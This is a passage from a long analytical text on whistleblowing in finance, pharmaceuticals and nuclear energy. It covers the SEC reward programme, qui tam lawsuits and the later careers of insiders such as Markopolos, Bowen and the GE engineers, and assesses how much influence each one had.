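A good tip accomplishes little if the regulator cannot use it, as Harry Markopolos found. Around 2000 his employer, an investment firm in Boston, asked him to design a product to compete with Bernard Madoff's fund. He tried to reproduce Madoff's results and concluded they were impossible. The fund's reported value rose in an almost straight line, and its supposed strategy would have needed more options contracts than existed on the exchange. He wrote to the SEC several times. His most detailed memo, in 2005, listed about thirty warning signs.

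The SEC investigated and found no fraud. Its inspector general later concluded that staff had never taken the basic step of confirming Madoff's trades with an outside party. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had and he confessed to his sons. Markopolos had been right about the fraud for eight years but had not been able to stop it. He never had the false trading records, which someone in Madoff's office could have copied.

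Markopolos told Congress in 2009 that the SEC should pay for tips. The agency already had a reward program, but it covered only insider trading and had paid less than $160,000 in total over two decades. In 2010 Congress created a much larger one as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Markopolos's testimony was one of several arguments for the change, and lawmakers had to respond to the crisis anyway.

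Under the new scheme, a person begins by giving the SEC a tip. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the person must offer it before the SEC asks. Outside analysts and former employees can qualify. SEC staff decide which tips to pursue. A tip may start an investigation or help one already under way. If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, the person can claim an award of 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

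The award is based on the amount the SEC collects, not the amount it orders a company to pay. If the SEC orders a company to pay $10 million but recovers only $4 million, the award will be between $400,000 and $1.2 million. It will probably be the full $1.2 million, because the SEC presumes the maximum award when that is $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. In one case described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions and pointed them to witnesses, but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing.

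For larger awards, the SEC bases the percentage on how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped afterwards. Reporting internally first can raise the percentage. Taking part in the fraud or waiting too long to report can lower it, and the SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025. A former employee who waits a few years to report may therefore receive a smaller award.

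The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275, so only about 15% of those whose claims it decided received an award. Most people who send a tip never reach that stage, because their information does not lead to a penalty.

Annual SEC whistleblower awards vary widely because a few very large cases dominate the totals. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and just over $60 million in 2025. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a review of the year by the law firm WilmerHale. The same review shows that SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in 2024 to 348 in 2026. Awards follow penalties,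 often by years, so this decline may well reduce the number of future awards.

The SEC did not say how many of the 2025 recipients were insiders. In earlier annual reports, it said that roughly six or seven in ten recipients were current or former insiders, most of whom had first raised the problem inside the company. The other recipients were outsiders, such as analysts and investors who had lost money.

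These awards are better evidence of influence than the studies of share prices and penalties, because the SEC pays only after deciding that the information led to the result or significantly helped it. Few official bodies make that judgement case by case. SEC staff know what information they had before the tip arrived and how they used the tip. But they cannot know whether someone else would have come forward six months later, and the agency has an interest in showing that its programme works.

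### Richard Bowen and Citigroup

Richard Bowen (not connected to the study above) became a chief underwriter at Citigroup in 2006. His staff checked home loans that the bank bought from other lenders, mostly to resell. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that he had discovered that year that about 60% of the loans were defective, meaning that they broke the bank's own rules or lacked required documents. In 2007 the figure passed 80%. Citigroup had promised its buyers that the loans were sound, so it might have to take many of them back.

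Bowen warned his managers repeatedly. On 3 November 2007 he emailed four senior figures, including Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, resigned the next day because of enormous losses on mortgage investments that the bank already knew about, not because of the email.

Citigroup reduced Bowen's duties, and he left in early 2009. He had given the SEC testimony and documents while still employed there. After leaving, he taught accounting at the University of Texas at Dallas and no longer depended on a bank for his salary. In April 2010 he testified publicly before the commission, which used his account in its final report the following year. His information was more than two years old by the time he testified, but its age hardly mattered because the commission was investigating what had happened in 2006 and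 2007.

Bowen's testimony put on the public record that a senior underwriter had warned Citigroup's leadership about bad loans before the worst of the crisis. Its effect on what happened to the bank is much harder to see. In 2014 Citigroup agreed to pay $7 billion to settle claims over mortgage investments it had sold, but prosecutors had plenty of other evidence, including an email in which one of its traders predicted that half of a set of loans might fail. No senior Citigroup executive went to prison over the loans. Bowen's warnings also hadn't stopped the bank from buying loans when that would have helped most. He followed almost all the usual advice to insiders, including putting his objections in writing, but he mainly achieved a better account of a disaster that had already happened.

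### Greg Smith and Goldman Sachs

Greg Smith sold equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on share prices, for the investment bank Goldman Sachs in London. On 14 March 2012, the day he resigned, the *New York Times* published his article *Why I Am Leaving Goldman Sachs*. He wrote that the bank now cared more about making money from its clients than about serving them, and that he had heard five managing directors call clients "muppets". He also wrote that he knew of no illegal behaviour.

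This arguably still counts as whistleblowing under the broad definition, because he accused his employer of a practice he thought immoral. But his accusation gave a regulator very little to investigate, because selling a client a poor investment can be lawful and he named no client or transaction. His evidence was mostly what he had heard colleagues say.

Goldman's shares fell by more than 3% that day, wiping about $2 billion off the bank's value. The drop was larger than the average five-day fall after formal allegations of financial wrongdoing, even though his article alleged no crime. The bank's leaders rejected his description, and after an internal inquiry the bank said it had found nothing to support his claims. It also told reporters that he had asked for a large pay rise and not received it. Resigning invites this kind of attack on a person's motives, and this one had some force because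 he published a book about the bank that October.

Smith's article started a wide debate about how banks treat their clients and gave Goldman's critics an insider's account. No law or penalty can be traced to it. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive whom Smith blamed for the decline, kept his job until 2018. Goldman had already reviewed its standards for dealing with clients and published the results in January 2011, after paying $550 million to settle an SEC case about a mortgage investment. Any later improvement in how it treated clients could as easily have come from that case as from Smith's article.

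## Evidence from pharmaceuticals: court cases that outlast the job

Richard Bowen's evidence about Citigroup had little public effect until a commission created by Congress heard it. An employee of a drug company can take similar evidence directly to a federal court under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. Illegal marketing of a drug can also defraud the government, because public insurance programmes such as Medicare pay for many prescriptions.

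Many of the cases against drug companies concern off-label marketing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the manufacturer may not promote those uses. If a company persuades a doctor to prescribe an epilepsy drug for back pain, and Medicare pays for a use it does not cover, the company may have caused a false claim, even though the doctor was free to prescribe the drug.

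### How a qui tam suit works

The whistleblower, nearly always with a lawyer, first files a complaint under seal, so that the government can read it but the company and the public cannot. A judge can dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*). The law also bars suits that copy an earlier one or repeat allegations already public.

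The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, but it can ask the court for six-month extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years. Investigators interview the whistleblower and other witnesses and use subpoenas to obtain the company's records.

Next, the department decides whether to join the suit. It joins and leads about a quarter of these suits, and the company ends up paying in nearly all of those. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, but such suits seldom recover much. The judge normally unseals the complaint at this stage, and the company has to answer it. The company can settle at any time.

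A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money if the Justice Department joined the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not. If the department joins a case that settles for $40 million, the whistleblower receives $6 million to $10 million before tax and legal fees.

These cases can last much longer than the jobs of the people who bring them. In 2012 two employees of Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sued over its promotion of two HIV drugs, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions*. The government declined to join, but the two continued, and in 2024 a jury found that Janssen had caused 159,574 false claims. The judge set a penalty of $8,000 for each, or about $1.28 billion, and added $360 million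 in tripled damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025). Janssen has appealed.

Marta's knowledge of safety tests went out of date because legislators wanted to know about the current ones. A fraud case concerns what a company did in particular years, so a memo from 2012 is just as useful in 2024, even if the employee who provided it has left the company. Subpoenas can also produce documents that the employee never saw, and she has a formal role in the case until it ends.

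However, because the whistleblower is suing on the government's behalf, the government can ask a judge to end the case. Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025) describes an appeals court ruling that confirmed judges' broad discretion to grant such requests over the whistleblower's objections. The same court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a former director at a company that ran trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The government had argued that her challenge to the trials conflicted with public health policy, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Feds' Toss Of Relator's Pfizer Vaccine Suit*.

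Some defendants argue that the Constitution does not let private people bring these suits. In September 2026 another appeals court rejected one version of this argument and sent two other versions back to the trial court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Challenges in two more appeals courts were still pending.

### What 26 whistleblowers went through

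For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello identified 42 people who had brought 17 federal cases that drug companies settled between January 2001 and March 2009. They interviewed 26 of them, 22 of whom had worked for the accused company.

Sixteen of the 22 insiders discovered the problem when they were new to their jobs, ten after joining the company and six after a promotion. This fits the argument that employees gradually adopt their employer's outlook, since a newcomer may be shocked by something longer-serving colleagues have stopped noticing.

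Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to fix matters internally. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 and told them to follow orders, and assured four others that the conduct was legal. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to file a qui tam suit. The rest filed after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them.

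Fourteen of the insiders took an active part in the investigation once it started. Whistleblowers recorded meetings, taped phone calls with colleagues and copied files. One passed off visiting FBI agents as computer technicians. Most of this requires still working at the company. A qui tam suit therefore gives an employee a reason to stay for a while and gather evidence, even if she expects the case to continue long after she leaves.

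The cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and the longest took nine. Eighteen insiders reported pressure from their company, which ranged from more difficult sales territories to bribes, threats and dismissal. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and 13 whistleblowers had health problems they linked to stress.

All 26 eventually received money. The median payment was $3 million after tax and legal fees, and the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry afterwards, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs. Most of the whistleblowers thought the payment was small compared with what they had lost because of the case, but 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

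The sample includes only successful cases. Whistleblowers whose suits failed went through some of the same trouble for no money, so their experience was probably worse. The findings also depend on what people remembered and were willing to tell an interviewer.

Lawyers who defend drug companies attacked the study on the Drug & Device Law Blog. They complained that the researchers had interviewed no prosecutors, manufacturers or unsuccessful whistleblowers. They ridiculed the finding that none of the 26 whistleblowers said the reward had motivated them, and suggested that if so, the government could keep the money. They also disputed the study's claim that the law ignores how much insiders contribute and suffer. Justice Department guidelines had recommended larger rewards for both reasons since 1996. The lawyers added that the lead author had been an expert witness against the drug company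 Merck.

The critics are right to distrust what people say about their own motives, and they seem to be right about the guidelines. Their objections weaken the finding about careers less, because people can more easily give a flattering account of why they sued than of where they work. Even if all 16 people who gave no interview were insiders who stayed in the industry, 20 of 38 insiders would still have left it. But the study had no comparison group, and some sales representatives who kept quiet would also have left over the same years. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers and found a much smaller average loss, about 7% to 9% of income.

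### What happens when rewards rise

Dey and colleagues also tested whether money affects whistleblowing, using 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. The suits covered all industries, but 56% alleged fraud against the federal health department. The United States has 94 federal trial districts, grouped into regions that each have an appeals court. On three occasions, an appeals court made suing more rewarding in its region. In 2002, for example, one ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. The researchers compared the change in suits in the affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same period.

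The affected districts received 6.9% more suits, and the Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5% longer, or about five extra months for an investigation of average length (409 days). Dey and colleagues took the longer investigations as a sign that the information was more valuable, because the department can drop a baseless case quickly. An overworked department would also take longer, so length is an imperfect measure of a suit's quality. However, the department also joined a slightly larger share of the suits, and a slightly larger share settled, which would be surprising if the extra suits were mostly worthless.

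When rewards rose, the share of suits in which an employee had first complained internally did not fall. This is reassuring because critics fear that rewards lead employees to go straight to the authorities instead of telling their employer. But the data cover only people who ended up suing, so they leave out cases in which a company fixed the problem after an internal report. Employees who sued after complaining internally said the company ignored the problem 60% of the time and opened an investigation 6% of the time.

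The increase in suits shows that money persuades some people, whatever the 26 interviewees said about themselves. It does not show how many would sue without a reward, because the courts only made an already large reward larger. The reward also matters to people who don't think they are suing for the money, because lawyers often take these cases for a share of the reward, and few employees could otherwise afford to fight a drug company.

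### From sealed complaints to public knowledge

Doctors and patients get no warning from a complaint while it is sealed. David Franklin, a former employee of the drug company Parke-Davis, sued in August 1996 over its promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for other conditions. His complaint stayed sealed for more than three years, until January 2000.

Whistleblowers' complaints can reveal a great deal about an industry once courts unseal them. In *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011) analysed 41 complaints by 55 whistleblowers in 18 cases, and put copies of the complaints online. Most of the whistleblowers were sales representatives. Gifts or payments to doctors appeared in 85% of the complaints, and misleading presentations of the evidence appeared in 76%. About half alleged that companies had tried to influence medical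 journals, sometimes by writing articles for a respected scientist to sign.

Newspapers had already reported on some of these practices, but others were almost unknown. Nearly a quarter of the complaints alleged that sales representatives had looked through confidential patient records in doctors' offices for people who might take the drug. Some complaints described how companies concealed what they were doing. One company put labels on its off-label material telling staff not to use it with doctors, but made the labels easy to remove.

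Much of the marketing happened in private conversations between sales representatives and doctors, so the researchers thought that only a company insider or a doctor could have revealed many of these practices. But no court tested the allegations at a full trial, and some may be false. Several complaints about the same company could also make a practice look more common than it was. Together, the complaints still gave the public a description of an industry's methods that no single whistleblower could have provided.

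Some insiders reached the public without going to court. Lenzer (2005), in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, brought together five people, including Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, a former sales representative who had written and directed a film about drug marketing. She was not bound by a court seal, so she could say openly that companies bought records of what doctors prescribed and used them to tailor their sales pitches. But she had no power to make a company hand over its files.

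### Whether the marketing changed

Qui tam suits are good at making companies pay for past conduct. In the 2011 analysis, the 16 cases that had settled brought in $7.9 billion. Under the Act as a whole, settlements and judgments totaled a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, of which more than $5.7 billion came from health care, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that this total includes judgments under appeal, such as the one against Janssen, on which the government has collected nothing so far.

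There is much less evidence that the suits change what companies do next. Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011), in *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, tracked new Neurontin prescriptions among older people in two state drug programmes. Off-label use kept growing while Franklin's complaint was sealed, and grew about as fast after it was unsealed. By the May 2004 settlement, about five times as many patients were starting the drug for nerve pain or psychiatric disorders as for epilepsy.

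New prescriptions fell only after the settlement, and they fell for approved uses as well. Cheaper generic versions reached the market around the same time, so the settlement may not have caused the fall. The company paid $430 million, about two months of the drug's 2004 sales.

*The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017) examined use of the antipsychotic Zyprexa. Its maker, Eli Lilly, agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement in January 2009. In states that had joined the federal case, new off-label use had been falling by nearly 2% a month before the settlement and stopped falling afterward. There was no significant change in states that had stayed out of the case.

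This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The government accused Lilly of illegal marketing between 1999 and 2005, so a settlement in 2009 may have come too late to affect it. National news of the case could also have influenced doctors in every state, which would make differences between states hard to detect. According to Public Citizen's *Do False Claims Act suits deter off-label drug promotion?*, the economist and lawyer Elissa Philip Gentry looked at several settlements together and found that doctors significantly reduced off-label prescribing afterwards.

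Prescriptions are only indirect evidence of companies' conduct, because doctors could keep prescribing a drug for back pain out of habit after the company stopped promoting it for that use. Pfizer's record is more direct evidence. Pfizer bought Parke-Davis's parent company in 2000, so it owned the business when the Neurontin case settled. In 2009 it paid $2.3 billion to settle allegations about several other drugs. One was Lyrica, which the FDA approved in December 2004, seven months after the Neurontin settlement. If the allegations about Lyrica were true, that settlement did not stop Pfizer from committing a similar offence with a newer drug.

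The rules for the whole industry did become stricter. By 2011 medical journals had tightened their authorship standards, Congress had required companies to disclose payments to doctors, and the manufacturers' trade association had banned certain gifts. The whistleblowers' cases probably helped justify these changes, but so did congressional inquiries and the litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Stricter rules also don't guarantee that companies will follow them. Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert analysed whistleblowers' complaints, many of which described companies that knew the existing rules well and had trained their staff to get around them.

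## Evidence from energy: former employees as independent experts

A nuclear reactor can run for forty years or more, so an engineer who helped design one may know useful things about it decades after leaving the manufacturer. Most insiders' information becomes outdated sooner. But unlike someone who files a qui tam suit, a former engineer has no official role. She has to find people who will listen to her and, if she wants to continue for long, funding.

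### The three engineers who left General Electric

On 2 February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned together from the nuclear division of General Electric (GE) in San Jose, California. TIME's *The San Jose Three* describes them as middle managers. Minor had been responsible for the safety and control systems of many plants, and Hubbard had designed control rooms.

Bridenbaugh led the review of the Mark I containment, the structure that should hold in radioactive material if a reactor's cooling system breaks. In a Mark I, steam from a broken pipe rushes into a ring-shaped tank of water and condenses. Condensed steam takes up little room, so GE could keep the structure small. Tests for a later model drew attention to forces that the Mark I's designers had not accounted for. Bridenbaugh explained in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To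 Quit In Protest* (2011) that the sudden release of energy could tear the containment apart. He thought some plants should shut down until engineers finished the analysis, according to the news site Today, and he left because GE and the plants' owners refused.

Minor had lost confidence after a fire in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and the cables for the backup systems ran through the same tunnel. All three men also objected to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa. So they were both making specific allegations about GE's designs and warning the public about nuclear technology in general.

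As soon as they resigned, they called in the press and announced that they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot that would restrict nuclear power. TIME reported that nobody doubted their sincerity, but that they had offered no new arguments and that some scientists suspected that the timing was political. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards.

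A GE spokesman said the engineers had never told managers of "any broad concern". *In Memoriam* (2025), a tribute by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that worked with Bridenbaugh, says he had first pressed GE, the regulator and the plants' operators to fix the containment. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer can demand new tests of one structure without telling his managers he has doubts about the whole industry.

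### What the official reviews found

Congress began hearings sixteen days after the resignations. The record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills two volumes and nearly 1,800 pages. Robert Pollard also testified. He had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

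The day before the hearings opened, the NRC's chairman asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside specialists, to find out whether the four engineers had raised anything new. A GE manager answered that the critics had not come up with "a single new issue", according to the transcript of the committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976). The NRC (1976) told a congressman that its staff had met the three former GE engineers and concluded that their concerns were already receiving adequate consideration.

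The committee's own answer was slightly different. Its chairman, Moeller (1976), wrote in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony Before the Joint Committee* that most of the issues were familiar, but he listed six that were new to it. NRC staff had already looked at four of these and decided they were not a problem. A fifth was a proposal to make all control rooms alike.

The remaining issue was the sprays that pour water over the fuel if a large pipe breaks. GE measured where the water landed by running the sprays in air at room temperature, and the engineers objected that the water might behave differently in steam. GE replied that it had also run hot tests. In 1974 a Swedish manufacturer had found that steam could narrow the cone of water from a nozzle. GE then tested its own nozzles and found that the cone narrowed noticeably for some and hardly at all for others. It argued that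 this made little difference because each bundle of fuel receives water from many nozzles.

GE had told the NRC's staff about the problem, but the independent advisory committee had never received the minutes of a September 1974 meeting between GE and the staff. The staff saw no significant danger, although GE was still studying its earliest reactors. The engineers had not discovered the problem, but they brought it before the committee. This is the best-documented change that followed from their testimony.

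On many other points the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much they mattered. For instance, GE confirmed that it had found cracks at six of the 20 plants it had inspected, in a part that distributes water inside the reactor, but said instruments would reveal a serious break.

The engineers also told Congress about the Reed Report, an internal GE study from 1975, and implied that it contained undisclosed safety problems. General Electric (1978) maintained in a legal brief that the study was about making its reactors more reliable and competitive. Two senior NRC staff members read it at GE's Washington offices within a week of the first hearing and found no safety concerns that were new to the agency. An NRC task group reached the same conclusion in 1987, according to documents that Weisman (1990), an NRC official, sent to a plant operator. But the NRC had not kept a copy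 in 1976, so the public had to trust what the agency and the company said about the report. Congressional staff, opponents of new plants and campaigners continued to raise it for more than a decade.

The effect on California's laws is harder to judge. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by two to one on 8 June 1976 (*Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1976). Days earlier, the state had adopted a milder law, still in force, that bars new nuclear plants until there is an approved way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The Committee to Bridge the Gap credits the ballot campaign with this law. Legislators probably wanted to offer voters an alternative, but a state assembly committee had started hearings on nuclear power in autumn 1975. Proposition 15 had already qualified for the ballot when the three engineers resigned.

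### A firm that sold independent advice

Minor had three children to support and expected no one in the nuclear industry to hire him. His son told the magazine Guernica that Minor was prepared to become an electrician. Then activists, legislators and foreign governments began asking for advice, and the three engineers founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, named after their initials.

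In 1978 MHB assessed the risks of the Barsebäck nuclear plant for the Swedish government. Sweden later required Barsebäck to install a filter that would trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure, but that decision followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a separate government inquiry. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Austrian government consulted Minor about Soviet-built reactors in countries that could not afford to maintain them.

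Suffolk County, New York, hired the firm for its fight against the Shoreham nuclear plant. The engineers' testimony helped the county contest the plant's license, but the main reason Shoreham never operated commercially was that the county and state refused to take part in evacuation planning.

Minor reached his largest audience through film. He advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, in which operators misread a reactor's water level and nearly cause a meltdown. Twelve days after its release in March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake and part of the reactor's fuel melted. The coincidence greatly improved Minor's reputation, but nobody can separate the film's effect on public opinion from the accident's.

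### Fukushima and the reputation of a warning

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Five of the plant's six reactors had Mark I containments, and reporters sought out Bridenbaugh, who had retired by then.

TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* called the loss of power and the rising pressure "precisely the issue" that had driven him to resign. NBC Bay Area reported that the three engineers had feared the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake. The warning he described to ABC News was about a different danger, the violent forces that follow a sudden loss of coolant. At Fukushima, by contrast, the fuel overheated and pressure built up over hours and days.

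Bridenbaugh himself was more careful, saying that as far as he knew, the faults he had identified had been dealt with at Fukushima, at considerable expense. He blamed the earthquake, the tsunami and a Mark I design that was "less forgiving" than some others. GE agreed that it had strengthened American Mark I containments and said it had shared the NRC's required changes with the Japanese industry. GE's *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) denied that a smaller containment was weaker and pointed out that the hydrogen had exploded in the outer building, not in the containment itself.

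The strengthening of the Mark I containments is the most important safety improvement connected with Bridenbaugh, but his resignation may have had little to do with it. By March 1976 the owners of Mark I plants had already formed a group and hired GE to retest the containments, and several plants had changed how they operated to gain a margin of safety. Bridenbaugh had been managing GE's part of this work, so he may well have done more to change the Mark I as an employee than as a critic.

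Bridenbaugh was not the only one to doubt the design. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the NRC's predecessor, recommended discouraging new containments that relied on a pool of water to condense steam. In 1986 Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, cited an estimate that a Mark I had roughly a 90% chance of failing in a severe accident. Denton's worry is closer to what happened at Fukushima than Bridenbaugh's is. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants with similar containments to install more reliable vents, but it was responding to the disaster.

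### When a critic is an expert and when a partisan

In 1990 Arnold Gundersen was a senior vice-president at Nuclear Energy Services, a Connecticut company that worked for nuclear plants. He found radioactive material in an office safe and reported safety violations to the company's president, and the company dismissed him within weeks. His wife, Maggie Gundersen, writes in *Whistleblowing*, a post on the website of their organisation Fairewinds, that he testified to the Senate in 1993 that the NRC had deliberately tried to discredit his allegations. Her account is partisan, and she says that the industry and the NRC have ridiculed their work ever since.

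Gundersen became an expert witness and commentator, and in 2008 he joined a panel that advised Vermont's legislature on the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. The position gave him official standing to question the plant's owner, which was supposed to answer. The owner told the panel that the plant had no underground pipes carrying radioactive water, but in January 2010 radioactive tritium that had leaked from such pipes turned up in the groundwater. The next month, the state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant run past 2012. Federal courts later stopped Vermont from closing it, and the owner shut it down in 2014, saying it was losing money.

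He was less convincing after Fukushima. In April 2011 he suggested that a nuclear chain reaction in a pool of used fuel might have caused the explosion at reactor 3. Official investigators blamed hydrogen, and workers eventually removed all 566 fuel assemblies from the pool. When a critic usually says that things are worse than the authorities admit, listeners cannot easily tell when he is right.

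Taking money from one side does not settle whether someone is an expert. GE paid the engineers who defended its spray nozzles, and MHB's clients often wanted a case against a plant. The advisory committee could examine both sides' claims because they concerned particular parts and tests. TIME's readers had no way to check the claims, so it was reasonable for them to care about the former GE engineers' new allegiance.

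A former employee is probably most persuasive as an expert when she discusses only systems she has worked on and admits what has improved. Bridenbaugh did both in 2011, although he had opposed nuclear power for 35 years. Minor, by contrast, warned in his resignation letter that reactors endangered "all life on this planet," a claim on which his experience with control systems gave him no special authority.

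### The workers who stayed

The three engineers left two years before Congress gave nuclear workers a legal remedy for retaliation. From 1978 the Labor Department could order an employer to take back a dismissed worker and pay lost wages. The NRC could also fine the company.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the system twice in 1997. It reported in March that the agencies had improved the system but had not made some of the recommended changes. It urged the Labor Department to set realistic time limits for investigations, and the NRC to find ways to learn whether workers felt free to report problems. An NRC team had concluded in 1994 that the existing procedures did not protect workers well enough.

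For GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), auditors spoke to industry officials representing 52 of the country's 110 reactors, deliberately including companies that had fought whistleblower cases. Some officials complained that two agencies investigated the same allegation, that cases took too long, and that employees used complaints to avoid layoffs or bad performance reviews. These officials had no figures on how common such abuse was and doubted that anyone could collect them. Officials at the NRC and the Labor Department rejected the claim that abuse was widespread.

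The NRC found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases its investigators closed in fiscal 1996. Most complaints may have been baseless, but it is often hard to prove why a manager moved or dismissed someone. Companies also told GAO that they increasingly settled complaints before the issues became known outside the plant. Such settlements can restrict what a worker says afterwards, as one did for Joseph Macktal, an electrician at a Texas plant.

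In *When the Whistle Didn't Blow*, a University of Washington dissertation, Day (2014) asked why so many workers with a right to complain keep quiet. She studied Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington state where 177 underground tanks hold 56 million gallons of highly radioactive waste, and interviewed workers, managers, union representatives and regulators.

One night in July 2007, three workers there were struggling to restart a pump that moved waste between tanks. Their manager told them to start it by hand, against standard procedure, and they obeyed, although they could have questioned the order or stopped the work. Within minutes the line burst, spilling 85 gallons of waste and exposing workers to toxic vapours.

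Day concluded that the law affects workers mostly through the organisation that employs them. Workers notice how managers and colleagues treat people who object, and they judge their legal rights accordingly. She also drew on research about mental shortcuts to explain why managers can dismiss a sound warning. They may react to the person who raises it, look for a hidden motive, or think a catastrophe too unlikely to worry about because it has never happened at the site. This fits the earlier finding that companies' own procedures seemed to do more than state whistleblowing laws did. But Hanford has an unusual history of military secrecy, and workers at an ordinary power station may behave differently.

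### Former oil company scientists and a contractor

Day cites the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, as another place where people knew of failures but were afraid to speak up. The oil industry's best-known former insiders, however, have spoken about climate change.

Ed Garvey worked for Exxon around 1980 on a project that measured carbon dioxide aboard one of its oil tankers. Martin Hoffert, a physicist, consulted on the company's climate research in the 1980s. Both testified to a House subcommittee in October 2019. Hoffert said that Exxon had publicly promoted views that its own scientists knew were wrong. The company denies misleading the public and says its scientists published their findings openly.

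The two scientists' information was old, but that didn't matter because the inquiry was about the past, as it was when Richard Bowen testified about Citigroup. But journalists had published many of the company's internal documents in 2015, so the scientists mostly explained and confirmed a record that was already public. Seven weeks after the hearing, a New York judge cleared the company of defrauding investors about the cost of climate rules, in a case decided on its accounting rather than its early research.

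Caroline Dennett, a contractor who had surveyed safety attitudes among Shell's workers for 11 years, ended her work with the company on 23 May 2022, the day before its annual shareholder meeting. In a public video and an email to executives and about 1,400 staff, she accused Shell of ignoring the harm done by new oil and gas projects. Shell replied that it was committed to net zero emissions by 2050. The next day, about 80% of shareholder votes supported its climate plan. In 2024, Shell weakened one of its emissions targets.

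Dennett gave up a major client, which suggests that she meant what she said. However, her work had been on workplace safety, and Shell's plans to produce more oil and gas were already public, so she gave shareholders a moral judgment rather than new information.

### Why some of the influence lasted

Bridenbaugh's detailed knowledge of the Mark I containment was still worth reporting in 2011 because reactors with that design were still running. American utilities run more than a dozen of them today, half a century after he resigned over the design.

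Paid consulting gave the three engineers time to keep learning. Minor worked at MHB until 1999, which would have been difficult if he had needed an unrelated day job and could read reactor studies only in the evening. Relying on clients also made the engineers somewhat less independent, since a county that opposes a plant is unlikely to keep paying a consultant who finds nothing wrong with it.

Official hearings could also update information that would otherwise have gone out of date. In October 1978 a board considering two proposed reactors in Oklahoma ordered GE to hand over the Reed Report for inspection by the project's opponents and their consultants. GE fought the order, but had to explain to the board why the report should stay secret. Shell's executives faced no such demand when Dennett's email arrived and could answer her with a press statement.

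## What speaking up does to careers and income

Gregory Minor stayed in the nuclear field as a consultant for more than twenty years after he left General Electric, but few people who speak up can start a firm with two colleagues and find governments willing to pay for its advice. The others' career options depend largely on how employers treat them.

Retaliation is punishment by an employer for speaking up, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or a lawsuit. Blacklisting is when other employers in the industry refuse to hire someone for speaking up. Either can end an insider's influence by taking away their access, money or standing.

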